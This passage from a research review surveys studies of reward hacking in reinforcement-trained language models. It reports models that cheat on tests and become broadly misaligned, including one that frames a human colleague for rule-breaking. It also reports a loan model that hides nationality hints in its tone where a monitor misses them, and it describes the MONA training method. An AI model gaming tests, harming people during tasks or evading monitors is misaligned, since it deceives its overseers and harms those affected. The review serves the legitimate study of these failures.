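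The model seemed to accept this, defending the view in debates and approving of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Predicting its behavior from its stated beliefs would have given the wrong answer. When the documents instead linked cheating to unrelated ethical views, models that learned to cheat adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could create a new association but couldn't override the existing one between cheating and bad intentions.

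The wider misbehaviour isn't predictable across models or runs either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's study with open models. The models often learned to cheat, but only some became broadly misaligned. In one test, a model could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Two runs of the same 7-billion-weight model, differing only in random seed, did this in 65% and 39% of trials. According to Jose and Stastny, the study also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

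Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no broad misalignment in two large models that learned to cheat on a wide range of programming tasks. During training, they told one model that cheating would be terrible and evil, which should have increased misalignment if defiance of instructions is what spreads to other behaviour. The model briefly cheated less, then went back to cheating, and its behaviour on the other tests hardly changed. Neither model was immune to misalignment, because supervised training could produce it in both.

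Models also don't always respond to the meaning of a prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a finding that sentences similar in form to an inoculation prompt can trigger misbehaviour even when they mean the opposite, and evidence that part of the method's effect comes from using any fixed prompt in training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated nearly every time when the training prompt contained an added sentence about passing the test, and almost never once the researchers removed it. Anthropic researchers warn in a separate study that it may be hard to tell in advance which wording will work. Anthropic still used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

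### Approving one step at a time

Another approach changes which scores a step gets credit for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own score and the scores that follow. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives each step credit only for its own score. That score can include an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later, but not what actually happens later.

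In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being correct but didn't check how much they covered. Suppose trivial tests and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the code then passes all the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, for a total of 1.9 with trivial tests and 1.5 with thorough ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the judge's reward, which is 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easier.

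Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward than MONA but produced worse code, as judged by better tests that the model never saw. In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor didn't catch. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

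Both methods received the same step scores, so denser feedback can't explain the difference. MONA makes behaviour more predictable from the text because a plan can gain credit only if each step looks good to the overseer. The feedback itself sometimes matters little. In the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. Under ordinary training, the model still avoided mentioning nationality and hinted at it instead, probably because the base model was already reluctant to mention it.

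Whether MONA works also depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues scored a summary by having a frozen model finish the task and checking that model's decision, the hidden hints returned even with MONA. Many process reward models also get their labels from sampled continuations, so their scores could bring back the multi-step cheating that MONA is designed to prevent.

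MONA doesn't stop cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. A model trained with it also misses good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could produce anything like AlphaGo's move 37, which expert Go players didn't understand until it turned out to be brilliant. For this reason they recommend MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and not for the models of early 2025.

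### Comparisons across feedback types

No published study appears to have trained copies of the same model separately on outcomes, step scores, rubrics and critiques, then compared how predictably the copies behave in new situations. Several experiments from 2026 compare some of these signals, but they measure accuracy rather than predictability.

Two papers suggest that models trained on richer signals can generalise worse. In *DemoPSD*, the accuracy of models trained with self-distillation (SDPO) on unfamiliar science questions peaked early in training and then fell, from 40.5% to 28.6% in chemistry. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) found that learning from a teacher's token probabilities lowered average performance on language and video tasks outside the training data, most of all in the smallest model.

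*LatentGym* (2026) tested richer feedback in the prompt. Models worked through a series of related tasks, with feedback between them, and the reward was the total over all tasks. Models trained with the standard feedback did better than models trained with full feedback, which contained strictly more information. The models given less information may have learned to work out more for themselves.

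The small rubric-training run in *Autorubric* had a better result. On IFEval, a separate test of instruction following, the model did at least as well after training as before on eight of nine types of instruction. But the paper included no run with outcome rewards for comparison.

Two other papers try to forecast the effects of training. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trains 66 versions of a model, each on 5,000 conversations that demonstrate one value from a written description. This comes close to forecasting behaviour from the text, but the training is supervised, so it can't compare kinds of feedback. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (He, Sieber and Saponati, 2026) measures, before training, how much better a model does with feedback in its prompt than without it. The size of this gap predicts how much self-distillation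 will improve the model, across several kinds of feedback and two model families. The forecast requires running the model with the feedback, and it covers only the model's score, not what else the model will learn to do.
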